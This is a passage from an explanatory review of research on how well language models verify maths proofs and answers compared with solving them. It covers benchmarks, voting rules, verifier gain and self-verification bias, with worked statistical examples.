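They suggest that checking is sequential, so several rushed readings can't replace a careful one. A simpler statistical explanation is also possible, because a majority vote removes a verifier's occasional mistakes but reinforces those it makes more than half the time. Suppose a verifier rejects a flawed proof in 40% of independent runs and a correct one in 5%.

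| Rule | Flawed proofs rejected | Correct proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 40% | 95% |
| Majority of nine runs | 27% | almost 100% |
| Reject if any of nine runs rejects | 99% | 63% |

Majority voting across repeated runs makes an overly lenient verifier accept even more flawed proofs. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) instead rejects a proof if any run objects, which catches far more errors but also rejects more correct proofs. Real runs tend to miss the same errors, so both effects would be smaller than if the runs were independent.

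*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 mini, using the original prompt, found around 90% of the errors in Hard2Verify under such a rule with eight runs. GPT-5 had rejected 79% of the wrong steps in one run. The 90% figure measures only the share of errors found, so a verifier that rejected every step would get 100%.

### Is verifying a proof easier than writing one?

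Pandit and colleagues also had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 judge their own proofs. For nearly every proof, the share of steps the model verified correctly was larger than the share it had written correctly. The researchers conclude that verifying tends to be easier than solving, and that a verifier may not need to be as powerful as the model it checks.

The diagonal is a poor dividing line for that purpose. (This objection is this reference's own.) Suppose a model writes a ten-step proof in which the first seven steps are correct and the last three are wrong, so it has written 70% of the steps correctly. Three verifiers then check it:

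| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Steps verified correctly | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every step | 7 of 7 | 0 of 3 | 70% | On the diagonal |
| Rejects only the last step | 7 of 7 | 1 of 3 | 80% | Above it |
| Rejects the last six steps | 4 of 7 | 3 of 3 | 70% | On the diagonal |

A verifier that accepts every step is right about exactly the steps the author got right, so its point is on the diagonal for every proof. A point above the diagonal shows only that the verifier did better than it would have by accepting everything, which happens whenever it rejects more wrong steps than correct ones.

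The second verifier meets this very low standard without reading the proof, while the third catches every error and gets no credit for it. Under the strict rule, the last step of a flawed proof is usually wrong, and 158 of the 200 proofs are flawed, so the second verifier's approach would probably put most of the test above the diagonal. If only two of the ten steps were correct, tossing a coin would average 50% and rejecting everything would score 80%, both far above the author's 20%.

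The three models did much better than the bar requires. Their published TPR and TNR are enough to work out the pooled figures:

| Model judging its own proofs | Steps written correctly | Steps verified correctly | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63% | 90% | 96% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 86% | 93% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 80% | 96% | 62% |

All three could evidently tell many of their own wrong steps from their correct ones. But the first two columns have different chance levels, as other direct and inverse scores do.

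Whole proofs support the claim better. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 proofs were correct throughout. When it checked all 200 proofs, it accepted 41 of the 42 correct ones and rejected 93 of the 158 flawed ones, for a chance-corrected score of 0.56. It was clearly better at recognising a correct olympiad proof than at writing one, but when asked for the first error, it named the right step in only 41 of the flawed proofs.

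### The same task on ProcessBench

ProcessBench used the first-error task a year earlier, on 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. The best specialised verifier on ProcessBench was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, which is trained to score the steps of a solution. Its balanced F1 was 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 58.0 to 2.5.

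Hard2Verify has harder problems than ProcessBench, and stronger models wrote its solutions, but other differences also matter. ProcessBench consists mostly of problems with a final answer, and its solutions come from open Qwen and Llama models. Process reward models usually learn to predict whether a step could still lead to the right final answer, which is of little use for judging whether a proof has justified a claim.

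ProcessBench also removed the most debatable cases. It gave each solution to three experts, added up to two more if the first three disagreed, and discarded the solution if no three experts agreed. This removed about 30% of the solutions. Even among the flawed solutions it kept from the hardest subset, the first three experts had agreed on only 48%. Hard2Verify settled disagreements through review instead, so it probably kept more of the cases on which good mathematicians differ.

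The specialised verifier, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, had a balanced F1 of 37.3, which is better than random guessing. Pandit and colleagues describe this score as well below random guessing, which they put at 50, but their baseline assumes that a guesser would name the right step in half of the flawed proofs. The proofs average about nine steps, so a verifier that answered "no error" half the time and otherwise picked a step at random would have a balanced F1 of about 10. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B found the first error in 28% of the flawed proofs, so it had some skill, though not much.

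### Grading whole proofs

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presents Google DeepMind's IMO-Bench, which tests models on both writing and grading solutions to the same 30 problems. The grading part, IMO-GradingBench, has 1,000 model-written solutions that experts marked from 0 to 7. The model being tested sees only the problem and the solution, and classifies the solution as correct, almost correct, partial or incorrect. The four categories are roughly equal in size, so random guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

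| Model | Points earned writing proofs | Right category when grading | Average grading error, as a share of 7 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 65.7% | 50.2% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 37.6% | 52.5% | 20.5% |
| o3 | 20.5% | 54.0% | 20.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.6% | 44.3% | 30.2% |
| o4-mini | 11.4% | 47.3% | 25.2% |

The model that wrote the best proofs was hardly better than o3 at grading them. It earned more than three times as many points as o3 for its own proofs. When grading, it chose the right category slightly less often than o3, though its average error was a little smaller.

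Later models do well on the same proofs when they only have to pass or fail each one and are given a correct solution for comparison. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, counted 6 or 7 points as a pass and tested verifiers on a sample of 200 proofs. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the experts on 85.5% of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 84.0% and the much cheaper gpt-oss-120B on 87.5%. A verifier that failed every proof would have agreed on 71.5%. The sample is too small to rank the three models.

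Grayzel also compared voting rules for three cheap models on all 1,000 proofs. A majority vote accepted 91% of the passing proofs and rejected 84% of the failing ones (the second figure is calculated from the published data). Requiring all three models to pass a proof lowered the first rate to 78% and raised the second to 93%. The two rules had similar overall agreement with the experts, so the choice depends on whether it is worse to reject a passing proof or accept a failing one.

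Having a correct solution to compare with probably makes up for some of what a weaker verifier can't do alone. When models had no such solution, Naik and colleagues found average balanced accuracies ranging from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The small models trailed the frontier ones mainly because they accepted more flawed proofs. The wording of the prompt affected accuracy even more than the choice of model. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27% because the model rejected so many correct proofs.

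Giving partial credit is harder. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, making 48 proofs worth between 0 and 7 points. They measured agreement using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements most. Two human experts scored 0.76. Models given ordinary prompts stayed below 0.70 when they had a correct solution and a marking scheme, and the best reached 0.53 without those aids. A majority vote over 16 samples improved on a single sample by only about 5% in relative terms. The samples were probably too alike to help much, since the study used a setting that keeps randomness low.

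The best recent comparison of writing and checking proofs, *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), uses university mathematics instead of olympiad problems. Models wrote proofs for 245 problems and judged 888 model-written proofs that experts had annotated. The last column counts a rejection as correct only if the verifier's reasons also match the experts'.

| Model | Proofs written correctly, undergraduate / doctoral | TPR | TNR | Balanced F1 | Balanced F1, reasons checked |
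|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.5% / 48.9% | 79% | 73% | 76% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% / 40.0% | 78% | 71% | 74% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% / 17.8% | 94% | 49% | 64% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% / 40.0% | 96% | 38% | 54% | 51% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 20.5% / 2.2% | 95% | 39% | 55% | 48% |

Claude Opus 4.8 wrote correct undergraduate proofs almost three times as often as gpt-oss-120B, yet both accepted more than 60% of the flawed proofs. Models that are good at mathematics can therefore also over-accept. These acceptance rates come from unusually difficult cases, because Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which an open model gave conflicting verdicts across repeated attempts. A verifier would probably do better on an ordinary mixture of proofs.

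GPT-5.5's TNR fell another 18 points, from 73.3 to 55.1, when its reasons were also checked. For about a quarter of the flawed proofs it rejected, it did not adequately explain what was wrong. Kong and colleagues asked their annotators to find the error that invalidates the proof instead of the first error, since model-written proofs often contain a harmless slip in notation before the real failure. A verifier that stops at the slip would get full marks for error location on a test that labels only first errors, even if it missed the reason the proof fails.

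## Solving and verifying the same questions across many models

The proof studies compared a handful of models on one kind of task. Lu and colleagues went for breadth instead. They had 37 open models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, answer questions from nine benchmarks, and had models judge their own and one another's answers. (The ICLR machine-learning conference lists the study as *Beyond Solving*.)

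| Benchmark | Task | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 3SAT | Find true and false values that satisfy 2 to 8 three-part conditions | 1,000 |
| Sudoku | Fill the 12 blank cells of a 9-by-9 grid | 1,000 |
| Matrix multiplication | Multiply two 4-by-4 grids of whole numbers | 1,000 |
| GSM8K | School word problems | 1,319 |
| AIME | American competition problems, 1983–2025 | 963 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge, multiple choice | 2,442 |
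| GPQA | Graduate-level science, multiple choice | 198 |
| MMLU (STEM) | Science and mathematics, multiple choice | 316 |
| MMLU (social sciences) | Social sciences, multiple choice | 308 |

Of the 37 models, 16 are base models, which have only learned to continue text, and 21 are post-trained, meaning they were trained further to follow instructions or to reason. All 37 answered the questions, but the findings on how verifying relates to solving and to model size come only from the post-trained models. Two further experiments, on resampling and on similarity between models, used 12 small post-trained models.

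The verifier's prompt described each answer as a student's, so a model judging its own work was not told that the work was its own. Lu and colleagues limited outputs to 8,192 tokens and discarded any without a marked final answer. If a reasoning model reached the limit before answering a hard problem, its output was therefore excluded instead of marked wrong, which may have raised some solving scores.

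### What verifier gain measures

Suppose a solver keeps answering a question until a verifier accepts one of its answers. Verifier gain is the improvement this would bring with unlimited attempts:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − solver's accuracy

Let s be the solver's accuracy. On each attempt, the chance of a correct answer that the verifier accepts is s × TPR, and the chance of an incorrect answer that it accepts is (1 − s)(1 − TNR). After a rejection, the solver starts again with the same chances. The answer that finally gets through is therefore correct with probability

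s × TPR / [s × TPR + (1 − s)(1 − TNR)],

which is the verifier's precision.

Take a solver that is right 60% of the time and a verifier with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 70%. In 100 attempts, the verifier accepts 54 of the 60 correct answers and 12 of the 40 incorrect ones. Of the 66 accepted answers, 54 are correct, or 82%, so the gain is 22 points. Here is the same verifier with two other solvers:

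| Solver's accuracy | Right verdicts | Accepted answers that are correct | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 74% | 43% | 23 points |
| 60% | 82% | 82% | 22 points |
| 95% | 89% | 98% | 3 points |

In the last row, the verifier is useful because it raises the solver's accuracy from 95% to 98%, even though it is right less often (89%) than the solver. Comparing their accuracies alone would suggest that verifying is harder than solving.

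An engineer can use verifier gain to decide whether a verifier is worth adding, but it doesn't show whether verifying is easier than solving. The formula can also be written as s(1 − s)(TPR + TNR − 1) divided by the share of answers accepted, so the gain is positive whenever the solver is sometimes right and sometimes wrong and the verifier does better than guessing. This condition is easy to meet, much like the one Saunders and colleagues set when they had models choose between two answers.

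The derivation also treats every question as equally hard. Suppose a solver is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the rest. With the verifier above, the formula predicts accuracy will rise from 50% to 75%. Accuracy would actually stay at 50%, because resampling can't help with a question the solver never gets right.

Lu and colleagues compared the formula's predicted gains with the actual gains from resampling for all 144 pairings of the 12 small models. A solver had up to ten attempts, and its last answer stood if the verifier rejected them all. Predicted and actual gains were correlated, more strongly with ten attempts than with three. This correlation supports using verifier gain to rank pairings, but the measure could still overstate how much each one helps.

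### Judging one's own answers and other models' answers

Among the 21 post-trained models, better solvers tended to give more accurate verdicts, but they did not gain more from checking their own work. Self-verification brought the smallest gains, verification within a model family brought slightly larger ones, and verification across families had the most potential.

Lu and colleagues think models favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning. As evidence, they cite models' higher acceptance of wrong answers from their own family. They also converted each solution into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how close the solver's solutions were to the verifier's. The closer they were, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. Across families, closer pairs also had smaller gains. A second measure of similarity, based on the probability the verifier assigned to the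 solver's text, gave similar results, with a slope of −0.183 for gain across families. Within families the slope was slightly positive, at 0.043.

Some of the model families are related. The four "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further, so 17 of the 21 post-trained models have Qwen origins. If similarity between models does reduce the gain from verification, this overlap probably made the advantage of cross-family verification look smaller than it would be between unrelated models.

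A strong model may also gain more when judging other families because many of their solvers are weaker. When it judges its own answers, the solver is strong, so there is little room for improvement and the few mistakes may be hard to spot. In the table above, the same verifier gains 23 points with a weak solver but only 3 with a strong one.

Some of that gain could also come from the verifier's own ability to solve the questions. Suppose a verifier solves 90% of questions and judges answers by solving them again, and 30% of its wrong answers match the supplied ones. If the solver is right 40% of the time, this verifier would raise accuracy to 95%, a gain of 55 points. Letting the verifier answer the questions itself would achieve 50 of those points. A cleaner test of family bias would have equally strong verifiers from different families judge the same wrong answers.

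Comparing models before and after post-training has a similar problem. Post-training raised solving accuracy by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 models and 35.4% for Qwen3 models. Afterward, both families accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from self-verification, but both, especially Qwen3, became better at verifying other families' answers. Self-verification gain should fall somewhat when the solver improves. For the verifier in the table, raising the solver's accuracy from 45% to 80% would cut the gain from 26 points to 12 with no change in the verifier. That arithmetic doesn't explain why the models accepted more of their own wrong answers, but the mistakes that remain after training may be subtler.

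An earlier study, *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), seems to show the opposite. It measured how much models improve by filtering their own answers, and found that the improvement grew with pre-training compute. It studied only base models, mostly from older families. Lu and colleagues also found larger self-verification gains in their older families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, than in the newer reasoning models.

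### Do reasoning models already check themselves?

Lu and colleagues suggest that the gains are small for Qwen3 and DeepSeek because these models already check their work while solving, which leaves few errors for a separate check to find. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

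The difference is too large to dismiss, but the count is crude. Words like "wait" and "mistake" can appear without any checking, and a long output has more chances to include one. If every 100 words had a 2% chance of containing a listed phrase by accident, 6% of 300-word solutions would count as self-checking and 64% of 5,000-word ones. The count also doesn't distinguish good checks from bad ones. And there are only four families, so the two that use these phrases differ from the other two in many ways, including accuracy.

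If the explanation is right, other verifiers should also catch few errors in Qwen3's answers, because Qwen3 has already removed the easy mistakes. If models are instead biased towards their own reasoning, an unrelated verifier should help much more than Qwen3 itself. Lu and colleagues' main comparisons average each verifier's results over all the solvers in a setting, so they can't separate the two. A more direct test would run the same model with its long reasoning switched on and off, and check whether self-verification helps more when it is off.

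There is also some evidence that self-verification can fail to help even when models don't check their work while solving. The models that Jiang and colleagues tested predate long, self-correcting solutions, yet they were almost never significantly better than chance at choosing among their own answers. Self-checking while solving may therefore explain part of the pattern in newer models, but it can't explain why self-verification fails in general.

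### Logic and mathematics against factual recall

Tasks that were easier to solve were usually easier to verify. But models verified answers to AIME, GSM8K, 3SAT and Sudoku more accurately than expected from their solving scores, and gains on these tasks were larger in every setting. Gains were smaller on CommonsenseQA, GPQA, both parts of MMLU and matrix multiplication.

Lu and colleagues argue that checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as supplying it, whereas 3SAT and Sudoku answers are quick to check against the rules. They also cite the theory of NP problems, but it has little bearing on puzzles this small. Randomly chosen true and false values would satisfy roughly half of 3SAT formulas with 2 to 8 conditions, and a Sudoku with only 12 blanks rarely needs backtracking. Checking each rule may still be easier for a model than solving the puzzle, but NP theory doesn't explain why.

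A matrix product can be checked without recomputing it, so they are wrong to see no clear shortcut. The checker adds up each row of the second matrix, multiplies the first matrix by those four totals, and compares the results with the row totals of the proposed product. This takes 16 multiplications instead of 64 and catches any single wrong entry, although several errors in one row can cancel out. The models may not have tried this method.

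Question format may also explain some of the difference. The four tasks that benefited most all have open answers, while the four knowledge tests are multiple choice, where two models can easily choose the same wrong answer. Suppose the solver and the verifier are each right 60% of the time, and the verifier works by re-solving. If their answers match 5% of the time when both are wrong, the gain is 38 points. If they match 60% of the time, as in one of the multiple-choice datasets studied by Kim and colleagues, the gain falls to 19 points.

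Answer format can't explain why matrix multiplication benefited less, since its questions have open answers. AIME did not fit the general trend between solving accuracy and gain. Lu and colleagues suspect that some models had been trained on similar problems. Separating the effects of knowledge and format would require asking the same factual questions with and without answer options.

### When verifying comes out harder

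*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, an ICLR 2026 paper, tests whether verification is easier than solving and reports that models are often less accurate at verifying answers than at solving the same tasks. The result held across several model families and in multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step problems. The abstract gives no figures, so it is hard to say how large the gap is or whether it remains after correcting for guessing.

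The paper reports that models were more reliable at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting incorrect ones, and that they missed small, local errors in otherwise correct solutions. They judged more accurately when the prompt included explicit criteria. Lu and colleagues gave their verifiers only general guidance, such as to consider whether the reasoning was sound, so better criteria might have increased their gains. Criteria can also backfire. In the study by Naik and colleagues, a demand for strict checking made GPT-5.2 reject many correct proofs.

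The two papers' main findings are compatible. A verifier can be less accurate than a solver and still improve the solver's results, as the 95% solver in the table shows. Verification accuracy also depends on the mix of supplied answers. Suppose a model solves 90% of questions, and as a verifier it accepts 95% of correct answers and rejects 60% of incorrect ones. On its own answers, of which 90% are correct, its verdicts are right 92% of the time, slightly more often than it solves the questions. On an even mix of correct and incorrect answers, its verdicts are right 78% of the time, which makes verifying look much harder than solving.

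The kind of wrong answer also affects how hard verification is. Lu and colleagues used the mistakes their solvers made, including those of very small models, and many of these were probably easy to spot. A solution with one small planted error is a harder test, especially for a model that tends to accept familiar-looking steps without checking them closely. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines the effects of question difficulty and of the answering model's strength in more detail.

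The standard of correctness can make an even bigger difference. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, took school and competition maths problems with correct solutions and damaged the reasoning while keeping the final answer. They shuffled the steps, removed an essential one, replaced the argument with a circular one, or deleted a premise from the question. Nine reasoning models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing the flaw.

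| | Solving the problem | Noticing flawed reasoning behind a right answer | Accepting a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT o1 | at least 94.7% | 25.2% | at least 90.5% |
| GPT-5 | at least 94.7% | 51.6% | at least 90.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | at least 94.7% | 83.4% | at least 90.5% |
| People | 80.8% | 74.5% | 83.1% |

When the final answer was also wrong, every model rejected at least 97.4% of the flawed solutions. The models were much worse at rejecting flawed solutions with correct final answers. A verifier that only solves the problem and compares answers would accept every solution in the middle column. The same strategy would work well on Lu and colleagues' maths tasks, where only the final answer counted.

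Sun and colleagues found signs of this strategy in the models' written reasoning, where they often solved the problem first and then approved the faulty steps. They also tested four open models on flawed solutions that the models had accepted, changing only the final number to a wrong one. This flipped between 50.5% and 87.3% of the verdicts. Replacing the model's internal representation of the right number with that of a wrong one flipped 52.2% to 85.6%. The models had good reason to reject a solution with a wrong final number, but the earlier steps were just as faulty when they accepted it.

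Some of these failures may reflect disagreement about what should lose marks. Every model did poorly when a step was missing, and people were close to chance on those solutions too. A teacher might give full marks to a brief solution with the right answer, although the instructions and examples specified that such gaps should lose marks. Models were much better at spotting circular arguments, which are harder to excuse. The comparison also slightly favours people, because they judged only solutions to GSM8K questions, while the models also judged solutions to harder competition problems and did worse on those.

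## How the question's difficulty and the answer's author change the score

Verifiers tend to do worse on harder questions and on answers written by stronger models. Most benchmarks can't separate these two effects, because a strong model's mistakes are mostly on hard questions. *Variation in Verification* (first posted in September 2025 and presented at ICLR 2026) separates them experimentally, and also measures how much it matters whether the verifier can solve the questions itself.

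### How the experiment worked

GPT-4o and 14 open models (2 to 72 billion parameters) each answered 4,444 questions 64 times. The questions come from 12 benchmarks and cover mathematics (2,347), college-level knowledge (1,196) and reasoning in ordinary language (901). All 15 models then judged samples of these answers, including their own, without being told which model had written each one.

The researchers measured a question's difficulty by the share of attempts that succeeded, averaged over the 15 models. They measured an author's strength, and a verifier's ability to solve questions, by the share of attempts it got right across a whole subject. To compare weak and strong authors' errors on the same questions, they kept only questions that every author had got wrong at least once and took one wrong answer from each author. They selected correct answers in the same way.

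An answer counted as correct if its final result matched the answer key, whatever the reasoning behind it.

### Harder questions: more correct answers rejected

As questions got easier, verifiers accepted more of the correct answers (the true positive rate, or TPR) in all three subjects and every model family. The share of wrong answers they rejected (the true negative rate, or TNR) showed no consistent trend.

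Re-solving would produce roughly this pattern. Suppose a verifier that re-solves each question gets 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones right, and 30% of its wrong answers match the supplied wrong answer. Its TPR then drops from 90% on easy questions to 30% on hard ones, but its TNR drops only from 97% to 79%.

One of the hardest questions, with a success rate of 7.5%, shows how this happens. Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls in the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. How likely are the bags to end up the same? Bob chooses from six balls, two of which have the colour that Alice moved, so the answer is 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the smallest models, got this right. GPT-4o calculated 1/5 and rejected the answer.

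To find out how common this was, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's verdicts on 5,000 correct answers at each level of difficulty. On hard questions, 39.1% of the false rejections contained a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution, which leaves most of them unexplained. Some may not be real errors, because the scoring also penalizes a verifier for rejecting a lucky guess or a bad argument for the right option. Lucky guesses are probably more common on hard multiple-choice questions.

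Some questions also count as hard because of their answer keys. One gives the premise that platypuses are mammals and asks whether it follows that they are reptiles. The key is "uncertain", presumably because nothing in the question rules out being both. When Llama 3.1 8B gave that answer, Qwen2.5-72B rejected it in favor of "no". Only 12% of attempts matched the key, and most people would probably agree with Qwen.

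The pattern held with two other prompts, a much larger verifier (Qwen3-235B) and a measure of difficulty that doesn't use the answer key. It changed for two Qwen3 models with long reasoning switched on, which also rejected more wrong answers when the questions were easier. Difficulty may well affect both rates for today's reasoning models.

### Stronger authors: fewer errors caught

Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers to maths questions, but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's wrong answers to the same questions. In all three subjects, nearly every verifier rejected a smaller share of wrong answers when a stronger model had written them. The author's strength had much less effect on correct answers, which most verifiers accepted more than 70% of the time whichever model wrote them.

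This pair of authors may exaggerate the effect, since Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B belong to related families and Lu and colleagues found that verifiers are more lenient towards related models. But the effect also seems to occur in Hard2Verify, where Claude Sonnet 4 rejected 62% of the wrong steps in its own proofs, which were the weakest of the three authors', and 44% of the wrong steps across all three.

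The likely reason is that weak models make errors that are easy to see in the text, such as contradicting themselves, slipping up in basic arithmetic or never stating an answer. GPT-4.1-mini checked wrong answers from all 15 models for these faults and found fewer of them in answers from stronger models. A strong model more often makes one early mistake and then reasons consistently from it.

The researchers give an example in which only the answer's author changes. Paul and Jesse each pick one of the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13) at random, and the problem is to find the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both pick 2 or both pick an odd prime, so the probability is 1/36 + 25/36 = 13/18.

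| Author | Mistake | Answer | Qwen2.5-72B's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Lists the cases correctly, then adds in the one with an odd sum | 1 | Incorrect |
| GPT-4o | Forgets that both can pick 2 | 25/36 | Correct |

Qwen2.5-72B could solve this problem, since it worked out the correct answer, 13/18, when it rejected Llama's answer. But when it checked GPT-4o's tidier solution, it repeated the false claim that both numbers must be odd and approved every step. A verifier that always re-solved the question would have caught both errors, so re-solving can't fully explain how Qwen judges answers.

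Mistakes in the answer keys could produce a similar decline. If 1% of the keys are wrong and a model really fails on 3% of questions, about a quarter of its apparent errors are right answers, which a verifier is correct to accept. For a model that fails on half the questions, that share is about 1%. Wrong keys may account for part of the decline, but more than half of the keys would have to be wrong to explain the whole drop from 68% to 17%.

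Weak authors' errors are easier to catch, so weak authors also gain more from a verifier. On 181 maths problems of moderate difficulty, Gemma 2 9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma 2 27B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference was 2.5 points. On the same problems, GPT-4o used an average of 193 tokens to judge Qwen3-4B's answers and 482 to solve the problems itself. Accuracy was practically the same either way (95.4% and 95.2%), though Qwen3-4B had already reached 93.8% without help.

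### When a better solver is a better verifier

Over all questions together, models that solved more of them also judged answers more accurately, and the relationship was close to a straight line. It looks different when the questions are split by difficulty. These are approximate figures for mathematics:

| Attempts that succeed, all models | Verifiers compared | Questions they solve | Balanced accuracy |
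|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B | 40% and 60% | 70% for both |
| 40–50% | A weaker model and Qwen3-32B | 50% and 80% | 70% and 75% |
| 90–100% | Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B | Nearly 100% for both | About 10 points apart |

Both models can solve the easy questions, so the researchers suggest that the models differ in their ability to spot a subtle mistake in someone else's reasoning. The example of the primes fits this explanation.

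The paper's explanation for the hard questions is that a verifier's judgement improves only after it reaches a certain level of solving ability, and that none of the models reached it. This describes the plateau more than it explains it. A verifier that re-solved every question would gain at least half a point of balanced accuracy for each extra point of solving ability, provided its chance of repeating the supplied mistake stayed the same. Qwen3-32B's solving ability was 20 points higher on the hard questions and 30 points higher on the medium ones, so its balanced accuracy should have been at least 10 and 15 points higher. The actual gains were about 0 and 5 points, so Qwen3-32B seems to have left much of its solving ability unused when it judged answers.

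On hard questions in ordinary-language reasoning, balanced accuracy fell below 50%. Re-solving can explain this too. Suppose a question has three options, the verifier always picks a wrong one, and wrong choices are spread evenly. The verifier never accepts a correct answer, and it rejects a wrong answer only when the author chose the other wrong option, which happens half the time. Its balanced accuracy is (0% + 50%) / 2 = 25%. With the same even spread, re-solving gives less than 50% whenever the verifier is less accurate than random guessing when it answers the question itself. The effect is hard to see in the knowledge questions, which have ten options, because even a verifier that was always wrong would get 44%.

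### One set of questions, two different tests

An examiner who chooses who writes the wrong answers also chooses how difficult the test is. In an example with invented numbers, two verifiers, X and Y, can each solve 70% of 100 questions. The examiner makes two versions of the test, each with a correct and a wrong answer to every question. The correct answers are the same in both versions, but a weak model writes the wrong answers for one and a strong model writes them for the other.

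| | Verifier X | Verifier Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 90% | 76% |
| Weak author's errors rejected | 70% | 74% |
| Strong author's errors rejected | 20% | 54% |
| Balanced accuracy, weak author | 80% | 75% |
| Balanced accuracy, strong author | 55% | 65% |

X's chance-corrected score is 0.60 on one version and 0.10 on the other, although X and the questions are the same in both. X looks like a better verifier than Y when the errors are crude, but a worse one when they are subtle.

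A benchmark that takes all its wrong answers from one model therefore measures how well verifiers catch that model's errors. In MR-GSM8K, for example, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote all the solutions. Such a benchmark also becomes less relevant over time, because people want to check answers from newer and stronger models. Using several authors and reporting a separate TNR for each would help, as long as their wrong answers are to the same questions. If each author supplies wrong answers only to the questions it happens to fail, the stronger author's errors will come from harder questions, and differences in TNR will again reflect both the author and the question's difficulty.

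### Natural and planted errors

An error can be natural, made by a model or person while trying to answer, or planted on purpose. The examiner knows what the planted flaw is, and because the rest of the solution is usually sound, the flawed step may stand out by clashing with the steps around it. But an expert can plant a flaw that looks reasonable, and a weak model's natural errors include the obvious contradictions described above.

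*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains five datasets of correct and flawed solutions. Experts checked the solutions and recorded the errors in the flawed ones, and the evaluation used only items the experts had marked as reliable. One dataset, CELS, has three parts, covering law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language based on formal logic. Experts labelled every sentence in CELS.

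| Dataset | Source of the flaws | Accept everything (F1) | Best model's verdicts (F1) | Best model names the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA (medicine) | Natural errors by models | 0.44 | 0.94 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus (science) | Written by experts | 0.67 | 0.80 | 69% |
| Modified TheoremQA (mathematics) | Written by models | 0.67 | 0.87 | 87% |
| Python650 (arguments about programs) | Models arguing for and against each program | 0.51 | 0.97 | 77% |
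| CELS Law | Model-written solutions | 0.67 | 0.90 | 82% |
| CELS Lojban | Model-written solutions | 0.55 | 0.90 | 87% |
| CELS Surgery | Model-written solutions | 0.81 | 0.94 | 82% |

The F1 scores here are ordinary F1, so the third column gives the score a model would get by accepting every answer, calculated from the published counts. This baseline matters most for CELS Surgery, where it makes the score of 0.94 less impressive.

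The best model did worst on the flaws that experts planted and much better on the natural errors in medicine, so planted errors aren't always easier. This result doesn't show that they are harder, because the subjects also differ. A fair test would compare natural and planted errors in answers to the same questions.

Naming an error is also partly a matter of opinion. Recchia and colleagues showed the model o3 both the correct and the flawed solution to each science question and asked for the first error. Its description matched the expert's only 79% of the time, so the 69% scored by a model without that help is closer to the practical ceiling than it seems. In medicine, a single clinician named the recorded error in 34% of the flawed solutions, while the best model named it in 80%.

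The lowest scores came from a selection of the Python650 arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for the wrong reason. The best model identified the flaw in 40% of them, and human experts did so in 26%. The experts' low score suggests that many of these flaws are debatable. Sun and colleagues found that models were also weak at grading bad reasoning behind right answers.

Some planted errors are very easy to find. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 13 models worked solutions to mechanics problems, including 21 with one wrong step and 21 with no errors. Twelve models found at least 19 of the errors. gpt-oss-120b found 20 and raised no false alarms, although it solved only 11 of 52 problems of the same types. This is one of the largest differences in favour of judging in these studies. Solving the problems directly required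 long calculations without tools, accurate to about 1%, and a worked solution already contains nearly all of that calculation.

### Telling the model to look for a flaw

An inverse question alerts the model to a possible mistake by asking whether a solution is correct. In ordinary use, people often pass on mistakes without asking anyone to check for them. Two studies measured the effect of asking for a check. They mostly put the flaw in the question rather than in a supplied answer, so their scores don't directly measure performance on inverse questions.

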